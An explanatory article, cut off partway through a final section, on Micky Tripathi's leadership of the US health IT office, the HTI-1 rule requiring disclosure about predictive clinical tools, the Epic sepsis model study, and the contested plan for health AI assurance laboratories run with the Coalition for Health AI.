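# Micky Tripathi's leadership of the US health IT office and views on health AI

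## The office Tripathi led and the posts held from 2021 to 2025

Micky Tripathi is an American health data specialist who served as National Coordinator for Health Information Technology from January 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. The National Coordinator heads the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a staff office in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC sets certification rules for electronic health records (EHRs), the software hospitals and clinics use to keep patient information. In 2024 Tripathi also became acting Chief AI Officer of HHS and Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP).

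Tripathi influenced AI policy mostly through HTI-1, a rule that ONC finalised in December 2023. It required makers of certified health record software to show clinicians how developers had built and tested its predictive tools. In the same years Tripathi took part in discussions about a network of independent laboratories that would test health AI. The next administration restructured the office and, in October 2026, issued a final rule removing the transparency requirements.

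### What ONC can and cannot require

President George W. Bush created the National Coordinator's post by executive order in 2004, when most American medical records were still on paper. Congress wrote the office into law in 2009 and launched an incentive programme to move hospitals and doctors onto electronic records. In a July 2024 post for ONC, Tripathi put the programme's eventual size at $35 billion. The office stayed small, with roughly 180 people in 2024.

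The office's main tool is the Health IT Certification Program, which began in 2010. HHS issues rules listing what a record system must be able to do and which technical standards it must use, and developers must show that their products comply to get them certified. A 2020 rule adopted a data format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which every developer in the programme then had to support. Certification is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy/Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information* (2025). But hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some federal payment programmes, so a developer that stays out gives up much of the market.

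Other bodies hold the powers that a newcomer might expect ONC to have. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and had authorised more than 690 AI-enabled ones by December 2023. The Medicare agency decides how private Medicare insurers may use algorithms to judge whether care is necessary, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces laws against discrimination. ONC does not license doctors or tell them how to treat patients. It does write part of the law on "information blocking", which forbids doctors and others from improperly obstructing access to electronic records, but that law does not cover clinical judgement.

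Certification nonetheless gives ONC broad influence over AI, because most clinicians use certified products. In testimony to a House committee on 13 December 2023, Tripathi said that 97% of hospitals and almost 80% of ambulatory practices used them (*Statement of Micky Tripathi*, 2023). A press release from HHS (2023) on the same day gave slightly different figures of more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. A requirement placed on a few software companies therefore affects most American clinicians without regulating them directly.

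Tripathi made the link to AI explicit in spoken testimony, which ONC published as *Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation*. Record systems supply more and more of the data developers use to build predictive models, and they also display the resulting alerts and scores. For those reasons, Tripathi told the committee, ONC "started working on this from the day I took this job". ONC can attach conditions only to certified software and the companies that make it, so those conditions don't cover an AI tool that a hospital runs entirely outside such software.

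### Career before government, and the ethics waiver

Before joining ONC, Tripathi spent two decades working on moving health records between institutions. He was chief executive of the non-profit Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative for 15 years and spent about nine months at Arcadia, a health data company, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. According to ONC's profile, *Micky Tripathi*, he also managed an industry project to speed the adoption of FHIR and sat on the boards of four data-exchange bodies, including Health Level Seven (HL7), which develops FHIR, and the Sequoia Project.

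Biden's ethics pledge barred political appointees for two years from official matters in which a former employer was a party. It counted recent service as a director as employment, so the bar applied to organisations on whose boards Tripathi had recently served. On 30 March 2021 the department's acting ethics official lifted it for HL7 and the Sequoia Project. *Limited Waiver of Executive Order 13989 for Dr. Suhas “Micky” Tripathi* (Hall, 2021) allowed him to deal with both organisations, including on decisions about their federal funding. The waiver covered no other organisation, so the pledge still applied to Arcadia.

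Hall justified the waiver by arguing that a National Coordinator could not do the job without talking to the country's main health data standards body, and that both organisations already had close ties to ONC that a former director's arrival would not change. Those ties did predate Tripathi, as ONC had chosen the Sequoia Project through a competition in 2019 and adopted HL7's standard in 2020. Even so, the waiver let him help decide on funding for two bodies he had recently helped to govern. One of them, the Sequoia Project, received commitments of about $1.1 million over the following two years. Hall noted that Tripathi had no financial interest in either body.

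Much of Tripathi's tenure had little to do with AI. The Sequoia money went towards the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), common rules that let separate health data networks exchange records nationwide. TEFCA began operating in December 2023, and joining it is voluntary. ONC also revised the exceptions to the information-blocking ban and expanded the core set of patient data that certified systems must handle.

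### Executive Order 14110 and the first AI posts

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a government-wide order on the safe development and use of AI. It gave HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra a list of tasks with deadlines set in days. The main tasks and their deadlines, from the text in the Federal Register (2023), were as follows.

| Due | Task for HHS |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | Set up an AI Task Force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services |
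| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Direct HHS agencies to develop a strategy for judging the quality of health AI, covering assessment before sale and oversight afterwards |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Consider how to help federally funded providers comply with discrimination law when they use AI |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Publish a plan on automated systems in state-run benefits, covering notice to recipients and appeals to a human reviewer |
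| 29 October 2024 (365 days) | Set up a safety programme with a common method for identifying clinical errors caused by AI, and specifications for a central record of harmful incidents |
| 29 October 2024 (365 days) | Develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development |

The order also directed HHS to favour responsible AI in its grants. It could not expand the department's legal powers, which come from Congress, and Tripathi said in written testimony six weeks later that HHS was still exploring where it might need more statutory authority.

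Becerra had by then asked Tripathi to help coordinate the department's AI work in addition to serving as National Coordinator. The testimony gave no separate title for this assignment. Tripathi told the committee that HHS had already launched the task force, with eight areas of work, and said, "We at the department are AI optimists", but "don't trust without verifying". By May 2024 Tripathi was co-chair of the task force.

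HHS made Tripathi its acting Chief AI Officer that month, while it looked for a permanent appointee. He replaced Greg Singleton, who had held the post since March 2022. HHS had had a Chief AI Officer since 2021, but the executive order now required every agency to have one, to promote the technology and manage its risks, and the White House budget office required that officer to be an executive. The department did not give the date of the change, but Madison Alder of the news site FedScoop reported in *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* that the department's web page still listed Singleton on 14 May. The budget office's requirement took effect on about 27 May.

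### The July 2024 reorganisation

On 25 July 2024 HHS added the title of Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy to the National Coordinator's post and renamed the office ASTP/ONC. The change took effect immediately, as GovCIO reported in *HHS Aligns AI, Tech Strategy Under its Policy Agency*.

The reorganisation moved the department's technology and data policy out of the office of the Assistant Secretary for Administration, which also housed the Chief Information Officer. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), the offices of the Chief AI Officer and the Chief Data Officer moved to ONC, under a revived Chief Technology Officer post that had been empty since 2020. A cybersecurity partnership with the health industry moved to the HHS division for emergency preparedness.

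HHS said the change would "clarify and consolidate" technology policy and operations functions that three offices had shared, according to its announcement, which the trade magazine MLO reprinted as *HHS reorganizes technology, cybersecurity, data, and artificial intelligence strategy and policy functions* (2024). In an interview for FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*, Tripathi explained that the Chief Information Officer's duties were largely internal and a "huge job in itself", whereas AI and data strategy also involved the health system outside the department. He said HHS had been using ad hoc teams for this work. Under the new arrangement, ASTP/ONC would try out technologies and set policy, then hand anything meant for every employee's laptop to the Chief Information Officer.

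Tripathi said in Washington Technology's *Inside the HHS reorganization to prioritize AI and emerging tech* (2024) that only three people had worked on AI at department level before the AI office changed hands, two of whom had arrived shortly before. The Chief AI Officer was to report to the Chief Technology Officer, who would report to the Assistant Secretary. Tripathi said of the interim arrangement, "I guess I report to myself."

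The larger title brought no new authority over companies that build or sell medical AI. ONC's power over the industry still came from certification, and the FDA and the Medicare agency kept their own powers. Tripathi described the Chief AI Officer's job as coordination. He said most of the "real horsepower" sat in large agencies such as the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the centre's role was to find gaps and duplicated effort and to supply guidance that "doesn't stifle the operating divisions but also sets up some guardrails".

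Eric Wicklund, a health technology editor, suggested that the reorganisation might be a sign that the government was distancing itself from collaboration with industry. Wicklund (2024), in *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, noted that Tripathi had given up a non-voting seat on the board of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, only weeks earlier. Neither HHS nor Tripathi gave distance from industry as a reason for the change. HHS (2026) returned the three technology posts to the Chief Information Officer in March 2026.

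### AI inside the department

As acting Chief AI Officer, Tripathi was responsible for the department's own use of AI as well as its policy towards the health sector. According to the December 2023 testimony, HHS already hoped to "significantly increase internal experimentation" over the next twelve to eighteen months. Most of the examples were office work: notices of funding opportunities, contracting, hiring and modernising old computer systems. HHS also wanted to use AI in grant reviews to direct attention to riskier grants and reduce waste and fraud.

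Tripathi kept to that theme in office. In remarks summarised in GovCIO's *How Agencies Are Tackling AI for Health Care*, he called AI "a way of compressing that administrative time". He also recalled a survey in which 60 to 70% of doctors used general-purpose AI models to check for drug interactions. GovCIO's *HHS Reorganization Focuses on More Strategic Thinking About AI, Tech and Data* also reports that he expected more emphasis on internal uses and some relief for overburdened employees.

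Tripathi stressed that employees unsure of the rules might avoid AI altogether, so he wanted clear internal policies early, to keep people from "shy[ing] away" out of fear of breaking them. He made a similar argument to Congress for HTI-1, presenting transparency as a way to overcome doctors' reluctance. One early candidate for a common rule was the use of generative AI in peer review, in which outside experts assess research proposals. Tripathi told a conference in September 2024 that if NIH had a policy on this, the whole department should follow a consistent one, according to GovCIO's *Micky Tripathi* (2024).

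At the same event, Tripathi described a planned Office of Digital Services, whose teams would give HHS agencies technical help on demand so that they wouldn't need to hire their own. He also complained that the department's AI work was "already an underfunded activity" and needed more people.

Some of this was in place by January 2025. Filling the three senior technology posts had been "job one", and HHS did it just in time. Meghan Dierks, a Harvard Medical School professor and former chief data officer of a health software company, took over from Tripathi as Chief AI Officer on 30 December 2024. Alicia Rouault started as Chief Technology Officer and Kristen Honey as Chief Data Officer on 13 January, according to FedScoop's *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios*.

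On 10 January, HHS also published the strategic plan that the executive order had called for, the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025). Its four goals were more innovation and adoption, trustworthy development, wider access, and a workforce able to use AI. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that the plan had no immediate regulatory impact. President Donald Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025).

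The digital service had made less progress. HHS had announced it as an office in July 2024, but the formal notice of the reorganisation listed digital services only among the Chief Technology Officer's functions. In September, Tripathi still spoke of its teams in the future tense. The official due to oversee it arrived one week before the administration ended. The common policy on peer review was also still an aim when Tripathi described it that autumn, four months before leaving office.

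## The 2023 rule on algorithm transparency and Tripathi's case for it

Tripathi made his fullest case for HTI-1 in his written testimony of 13 December 2023, when he was National Coordinator. HHS now posts the testimony under titles he received only in 2024. The testimony describes HTI-1 as a proposal that ONC was still finalising, although HHS announced the final rule the same day.

### The argument for transparency

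Tripathi began with the simple algorithms that medicine has used for decades, which are fixed rules that experts draw from clinical guidelines and research. One of his examples was a rule to give a statin to anyone whose cardiovascular risk score is above 15%. A doctor who doubts such a rule can look up the guideline behind it.

To build a predictive model, by contrast, a developer runs software on the records of many past patients to find patterns that link their characteristics to an outcome, such as a later diagnosis. The model then applies those patterns to new patients. In its October 2022 blog post *Two Sides of the AI/ML Coin in Health Care*, ONC explained that fixed rules reflect how the world should work, while predictive models reflect how it actually works. Predictive models can therefore help where no guideline exists, but they also pick up outdated habits and biased treatment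 from the records.

Tripathi also testified that even a well-designed model can fail in a new place. The local patients may differ in age or race from those in the training data, staff may record information differently, and the data may shift over time. A flaw in a widely used model can affect millions of patients. Hospitals may not notice, because they often don't know what went into the model or how well it performs, while the developer does. He listed these "information asymmetries" among the risks of predictive AI.

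He cited research on models that had gone wrong in use, including a 2021 study of a sepsis alert and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The 2019 study found that a widely used model for choosing patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. This happened because the model predicted future spending instead of illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

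Tripathi's remedy was to require every developer to disclose the same basic information, so that users could judge a model's quality for themselves. He expected this to support a "dynamic and high-quality market" and thought transparency could be the "tipping point" for wider use of AI in medicine. According to ONC's April 2023 post *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care*, a presenter had told the office's advisory committee that clinicians were unlikely to use machine-learning tools, or might misapply them, until they had better information. Panellists said clinicians needed to know that someone had evaluated a tool in their own setting, that its training data resembled their patients, and that someone would keep monitoring it.

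The sepsis and racial-bias studies show that models already in use had serious faults, but neither tests whether disclosure leads hospitals to choose better ones. Disclosure works only if the developer has tested the model well enough to have something useful to disclose, someone at the hospital reads and understands it, and the hospital can act on it. A hospital can switch off a poor alert, but it is unlikely to replace its whole record system because of one, which weakens the pressure on the developer.

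### The FAVES standard

ONC summed up what it wanted from predictive tools in the acronym FAVES: fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. In the office's usage, a fair tool does not favour some groups of patients or perform worse for others. An appropriate tool suits the setting and the patients for which a hospital uses it. A valid tool accurately estimates what it is meant to estimate, both in the developer's data and in data from elsewhere. An effective tool has shown a benefit in real conditions, and a safe tool's likely benefits outweigh its likely risks.

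A tool can have some of these qualities but not others. For instance, an alert that correctly identifies patients with sepsis is valid, but it is not effective if doctors are already treating them.

Under ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), users would get the relevant information about a tool and decide "based on their own judgment" whether it was good enough. ONC did not set a pass-fail test for FAVES. It said specific measures or thresholds would be premature because industry and academic groups were still developing ways to measure these qualities and had not reached a consensus.

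### What HTI-1 required

ONC had required certified record systems to offer some form of clinical decision support since 2010. HTI-1 updated that requirement and divided the tools, which it calls "decision support interventions", into two types. Evidence-based tools apply rules that people have written. Predictive tools derive relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

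Whether a tool counts as evidence-based or predictive depends on how it was made, not on what it is for. ONC gave the example of the SOFA score, which doctors use to rate organ failure in patients with sepsis. A panel of experts defined it, so it would probably count as evidence-based. A model that learned to predict sepsis from a large set of patient records would probably count as predictive. So would a large language model that drafts clinical notes, if it supports decisions about what to write.

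A certified product must give users access to 31 "source attributes", or plain-language facts, about each predictive tool that its developer supplies. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists them in nine groups. The developer may mark 11 of them as unavailable.

| Group | Number | What the attributes cover | May be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's contact details, funding, what the tool produces and what type of output it is | None |
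| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | None |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Tasks, settings or patients for which the tool is unsuitable, and known risks | None |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, how representative and relevant it was, and whether the tool uses race, sex and similar data | None |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | None |
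| External validation process | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, how and on which patients | All 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own test data and in outside data, and studies of patient outcomes | 3 (both results from outside data, and outcome studies) |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone checks validity and fairness, and results in local data | 2 (the local results) |
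| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Both |

Evidence-based tools have a shorter list of 13 attributes. Most concern whether the tool uses particular patient data, such as race, language or date of birth.

The product only has to make this information available to "a limited set of identified users", so the doctor or nurse who receives an alert may not be able to see the information unless the hospital chooses to give them access.

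The developer's duties also depend on who supplies the tool. If the developer includes a predictive tool in its certified product, it must fill in the attributes and keep them up to date, even when another company created the tool. But if a hospital builds its own model or buys one separately, the record system need only provide fields where users can enter the information. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) that this holds even if the separate tool draws on data from the record system and delivers its results through it. The rule therefore left out many tools that clinicians see inside certified software, as well as all those that run entirely outside it.

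Developers also had to analyse each predictive tool they supplied for risks in eight areas: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They then had to reduce the risks they found, set policies for how they acquired, managed and used data, and publish a summary of these practices. ONC borrowed the idea of risk management from the financial industry, where information about how a model was developed and tested had not been enough to prevent harm.

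ONC opened the proposal for public comment on 18 April 2023, closed comments on 20 June and finalised the rule on 13 December. According to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, the rule took effect on 11 March 2024, about a month later than the date in the printed version. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to certify their products to the new criterion, and from 1 January 2025 they had to keep the disclosures current.

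HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy for models and did not require an official to approve one before a hospital used it. ONC wrote that its proposals were "not aimed at approving or guaranteeing the quality" of predictive tools. Tripathi and others pursued independent testing of models separately, through the plan for assurance laboratories.

### How the rule would apply to a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert in its record system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. The alert might flag patients before doctors recognise the danger, or it might miss them and distract staff with false alarms.

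Hundreds of American hospitals faced this decision with a model from Epic, a large maker of record systems. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, the study Tripathi cited. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

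The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but these were only 7% of the sepsis cases. The study covered one health system and an early version of the model, so its results don't describe later versions or every hospital.

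If HTI-1 had been in force when hospitals were choosing this model, some of the 31 attributes could have exposed the problem. The most useful would have been validity in outside data and the description of who had tested the model and where. Validity in local data would also have helped. But developers may mark these attributes as unavailable, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to run the tests. Before the Michigan study, Epic could have left them blank if it had no such results.

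The compulsory attributes would have revealed less. Epic would have had to report how well the model performed in its own test data, and a good result could have falsely reassured the hospital. A careful buyer might have read the description of the training data and asked whether those patients resembled its own. The list also doesn't specify which measures of validity a developer must report, so Epic could have given only an overall AUC. The hospital could not have worked out from that how many false alarms its nurses should expect.

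Even so, the rule would have left the hospital better informed. The hospital would have seen from a field marked "not available" that it had no independent results to rely on, and it could have tested the alert on its own records before switching it on. After the study appeared, Epic would have had a strong reason to include the results, because the rule would have required it to keep the attributes up to date.

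If a hospital had bought its alert from a separate company, the record system would have provided only the fields, and the hospital would have had to get the information to fill them from the seller.

### Objections during the rulemaking

Most commenters on the proposal supported greater transparency, but many objected to the details. The cost of compliance was a common concern. ONC had originally proposed to cover any predictive tool that a certified product "enables or interfaces with", which would have made record-system developers responsible for tools built by other companies. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* argues that these developers would find it difficult to manage the risks of such tools, and that the hospital or its partner should do so instead.

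ONC responded by limiting the disclosure and risk management duties to tools the developer supplies. It also dropped a requirement to document risk management in detail. But the final rule was more demanding in other ways. In *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*, the law firm Akin counted 14 source attributes for predictive tools in the proposal and 31 in the final version.

ONC also kept the end-of-2024 deadline, arguing that the technology was changing quickly and that much of the work built on functions that record systems already had. To give developers time to meet it, ONC extended nearly every other deadline in HTI-1. The EHR Association, which represents makers of record systems, welcomed the narrower scope but still considered the time too short for development and testing, according to Electronic Health Reporter.

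Developers also worried about trade secrets. The attributes on the final list are descriptions and test results, and none requires source code, the model's internal parameters or individual patient records. Selected users of the product can see the attributes, but only the summary of risk management has to be public. A developer may still have to reveal information it would rather keep private, such as weak results on its own test data or the criteria it used to select patients for training.

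Some commenters asked ONC to exempt AI tools that the FDA already regulated as medical devices, so that companies would not have to satisfy two agencies. ONC included no such exemption in the final rule. It said that the two agencies had separate powers and purposes, and that it had worked closely with the FDA on the rule. It also argued that manufacturers could meet both sets of requirements with much the same information, and that users would benefit from seeing it at the point of care.

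Others wanted to limit the rule to high-risk or strictly clinical tools. ONC declined, arguing that administrative software can also affect care, and cited research on racial bias in systems for scheduling medical appointments. Some commenters feared that the rule would cover general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT. ONC replied that the disclosure requirement would apply to a language model only if a developer of certified software supplied it as part of its product.

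A minority thought ONC was acting too early or beyond its legal authority. ONC answered that predictive tools were already spreading through health care. It also noted that Congress had defined a qualified electronic health record as having the capacity to "provide clinical decision support," without setting specific limits on that function.

Some commenters also complained that the proposal was too weak. Some wanted developers to validate their tools for all groups of patients, and one pointed out that the proposal didn't require testing for equity. ONC did not make such testing a condition of sale, but pointed to the attributes on validity and fairness, which would let users see whether a developer had tested a model adequately.

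The hardest problem for Tripathi's argument was that many hospitals have no one trained to interpret a validation study. HTI-1 required plain-language descriptions, which would make the disclosures easier to follow, but it provided no staff or money to evaluate them. ONC said users did not have to review the attributes, though some might have a separate duty under discrimination law to check the tools they use.

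## Assurance laboratories, industry self-governance and the Coalition for Health AI

### Testing models on local patients

Under HTI-1, a hospital could learn that nobody had tested a model on outside data, but someone still had to do the testing, and the results had to hold for the hospital's own patients. Roughly one in eight stays flagged by the Michigan sepsis alert involved sepsis. At a hospital where sepsis is half as common, that share would fall to one in fifteen, even if the model detected the same share of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients.

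Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said at a conference in 2024 that to know an AI tool works, "you actually need to validate it in the situation in which it's being used", according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

Many hospitals don't check their predictive models for accuracy or bias. In a January 2025 Health Affairs study, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the developer of their record system. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

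Tripathi's former office, ASTP/ONC, later found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Fewer checked all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, but these shares were up from 63% and 44% in 2023, which were close to Nong's figures. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and those that reported evaluating their models could have done anything from a full validation study to a quick check.

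### The proposal for a national network

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*. The medical journal JAMA published the article online on 20 December 2023, a week after Tripathi testified to Congress. Its nine authors included Tripathi, Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private group of health systems, technology companies and others that writes guidance on health AI.

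The authors were particularly concerned about models that no regulator reviewed, such as some tools for detecting disease early, scheduling appointments or automating billing. Researchers had already made more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But studies used different criteria, which made models hard to compare, and no public, nationwide system existed for evaluating them objectively.

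Under the proposal, a public-private partnership would support a network of laboratories that tested models against shared standards. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes how this might work. The laboratories would help clinicians judge models from record-system developers, other companies or their own hospitals. Tests could cover accuracy, bias and how well people worked with the tool. The laboratories could also help developers fix weaknesses and keep monitoring models once hospitals were using them. A national registry open to the public could hold the results.

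The paper also proposed a shared resource for developing and validating models. A small hospital could then have seen how a model performed on patients from several places without paying for its own study, but it would not have known how the model performed on its own patients unless a laboratory also tested the model there.

The JAMA paper discussed other arrangements, including laboratories run by the government, by companies or by individual health systems. In the Mayo Clinic Platform blog post *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, co-author John Halamka, who headed the platform, and Paul Cerrato wrote that purely local laboratories would leave smaller hospitals behind, while laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. The JAMA paper suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

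### Tripathi on the roles of government and industry

Tripathi had been more cautious when speaking for HHS. In his written testimony, he said the department intended to develop "a comprehensive approach to quality assurance" within twelve to eighteen months, possibly supported by an AI safety programme. It would work with AI developers on toolkits for continuously checking models, but would only "evaluate the need for development of an assurance lab project". A week later, he and his co-authors argued in the JAMA article that a network of laboratories was needed.

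Tripathi told Healthcare Dive in 2024 that most providers were "being judicious" with AI because they cared about safety and quality too. In almost every case he knew of, the tools helped doctors make decisions rather than replacing them. But he called concerns about the speed of adoption "definitely warranted" and supported regulation, warning that without "rules of the road" there would be "inadvertent and maybe even malicious outcomes".

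HTI-1 suggests a division of labour in which the government required disclosure and left measures of quality to industry and academic groups, although Tripathi did not formally set this out in these statements. In spoken testimony, he said the rule addressed "areas not covered by FDA regulations". Assurance laboratories would have given hospitals independent evidence without requiring the government to approve each model.

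This approach depends on the independence of whoever writes the standards and runs the tests, and critics soon challenged CHAI's independence.

### The board seat and the charge of regulatory capture

CHAI began in 2021 and relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. Its new board had nine members, including Tripathi and Tazbaz as non-voting federal liaisons. CHAI's first chief executive was Brian Anderson, a doctor who co-wrote the JAMA article. He expected about 30 laboratories to open in 2024. CHAI would publish their findings as report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

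Califf spoke in support at the launch. He said the FDA did not have the resources to create a framework for overseeing AI on its own and that the issue was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Remarks like these suggested to CHAI's critics that the government might hand some of its work to the coalition.

At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, asked Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's medical device centre, whether the agency would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members, and said that Mayo Clinic, which employed some of the coalition's leaders, had more than 200 AI tools in use. She said the arrangement did "not pass the smell test" and showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Fox in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. Regulatory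 capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to oversee it.

Shuren replied that the FDA might consider anything useful that CHAI produced. "But they don't work for us, we don't work for them," he said, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

On 18 June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA with similar concerns. They supported the agency's objectives but warned it against "outsourcing" its responsibilities to groups that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. They also asked how the laboratories' work would differ from the FDA's own approval of medical devices.

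Michael Pencina, a CHAI co-founder and another JAMA author, rejected the charge in comments to Fierce Healthcare. He said that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes, that the coalition had hundreds of start-up members, and that it had "no interest in pushing a certain regulation". He also said that Tripathi and Tazbaz had obtained the government's permission to join the board.

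Both officials had left it by early July. Tripathi explained in an email on 8 July that he now formally worked across all of the department's agencies, as acting Chief AI Officer and co-chair of the AI task force. That put him "into situations that could present conflicts, so we thought it best that I withdraw". He said the decision was "not a reflection at all on CHAI". The FDA gave a different reason for Tazbaz's departure, telling Healthcare Dive that it no longer needed to take part in CHAI as a non-voting board member.

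The withdrawals came about three weeks after the letter, but the timing does not prove that the letter caused them. The lawmakers had written to the FDA, not to Tripathi, and he had already become acting Chief AI Officer in May. But he had been helping to coordinate the department's AI work since 2023, so some risk of conflict already existed when he joined the board. Both the new post and the political pressure could have contributed.

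The critics had a reasonable concern about conflicts of interest. Halamka said in March 2024 that Mayo already had an assurance laboratory, which tested commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. Such a laboratory could end up judging its own organisation's products or those of competitors. Mayo, a founding member of CHAI, later employed Tripathi.

The charge of regulatory capture was harder to support, because CHAI had no legal power and its tests were voluntary. The charge would have become more serious if the government had required hospitals or developers to use the laboratories, or if buyers had come to expect the laboratories' approval.

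### From the 2024 announcement to the end of the laboratories

HHS continued to support the idea after Tripathi left the board. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, then HHS deputy secretary, announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson did not know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

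CHAI had not settled the practical questions either. About 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October to discuss who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for testing, how poorer hospitals would get the results, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

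Late in 2024, four House Republicans, including Miller-Meeks, wrote to Tripathi. They asked him to withdraw support for CHAI's model and questioned whether ASTP/ONC had the legal authority to create laboratories that would supplement FDA review. They were "particularly troubled" by the prospect of laboratories that charged fees and consisted of companies that competed with one another. They asked him to answer eleven questions by 20 December. A spokesperson for the office declined to comment on the letter.

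HHS's strategic plan, published in January 2025, was less definite than Palm had been. HHS cited the JAMA article and said that it anticipated the need for "a public/private approach to quality assurance" of health AI, given the number and variety of AI tools and the need to consider local conditions. It added that it "may consider whether there are areas where rulemaking may be appropriate", for example to encourage nationwide public-private efforts to validate AI. The plan did not commit HHS to issuing a rule or creating a network.

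CHAI abandoned the laboratories early in 2025. Anderson later attributed the decision to conversations with health systems, including one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to do the same for many more. He said doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring the tools already in use than about testing before purchase, which CHAI had assumed would interest them most.

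Anderson's explanation accounts for the change in emphasis better than for the end of the laboratories, because the plan in the JAMA paper already included continuous monitoring. The unanswered questions about payment and customers may also have contributed. HHS's public attack on the coalition cannot explain the decision, which came months earlier.

CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025, and its public statements were confusing. Anderson told members that month that "the assurance labs are not dead", and told Fierce Healthcare that the difference was one of "naming conventions". CHAI had just certified a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools supplied de-identified patient data, which BeeKeeperAI could use to test different companies' heart failure models in a secure system.

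This was close to the original idea but had the same weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that the partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but could not validate it locally for a health system. Most of CHAI's other new partners instead sold software that hospitals could use to manage and monitor their own AI tools. A hospital would still need money to buy the software and staff to act on its findings.

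Other organisations took up parts of the plan. The American Heart Association began work with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for predictive models in cardiovascular disease. *Misaligned by design*, a 2026 paper on generative AI in primary care, proposed a version for the Nordic countries. Existing medicines agencies, certification bodies and research networks would host the testing, and an independent body, rather than the companies selling the models, would control it. That design would address the American critics' main objection, though it would give public bodies a larger role than CHAI had planned.

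### The October 2025 op-ed and CHAI's reply

Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner op-ed in October 2025. They accused it of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and argued that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance. As evidence, they cited the Biden appointees who had sat on its board while HHS was planning third-party audits of AI developers. They wrote that HHS would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs".

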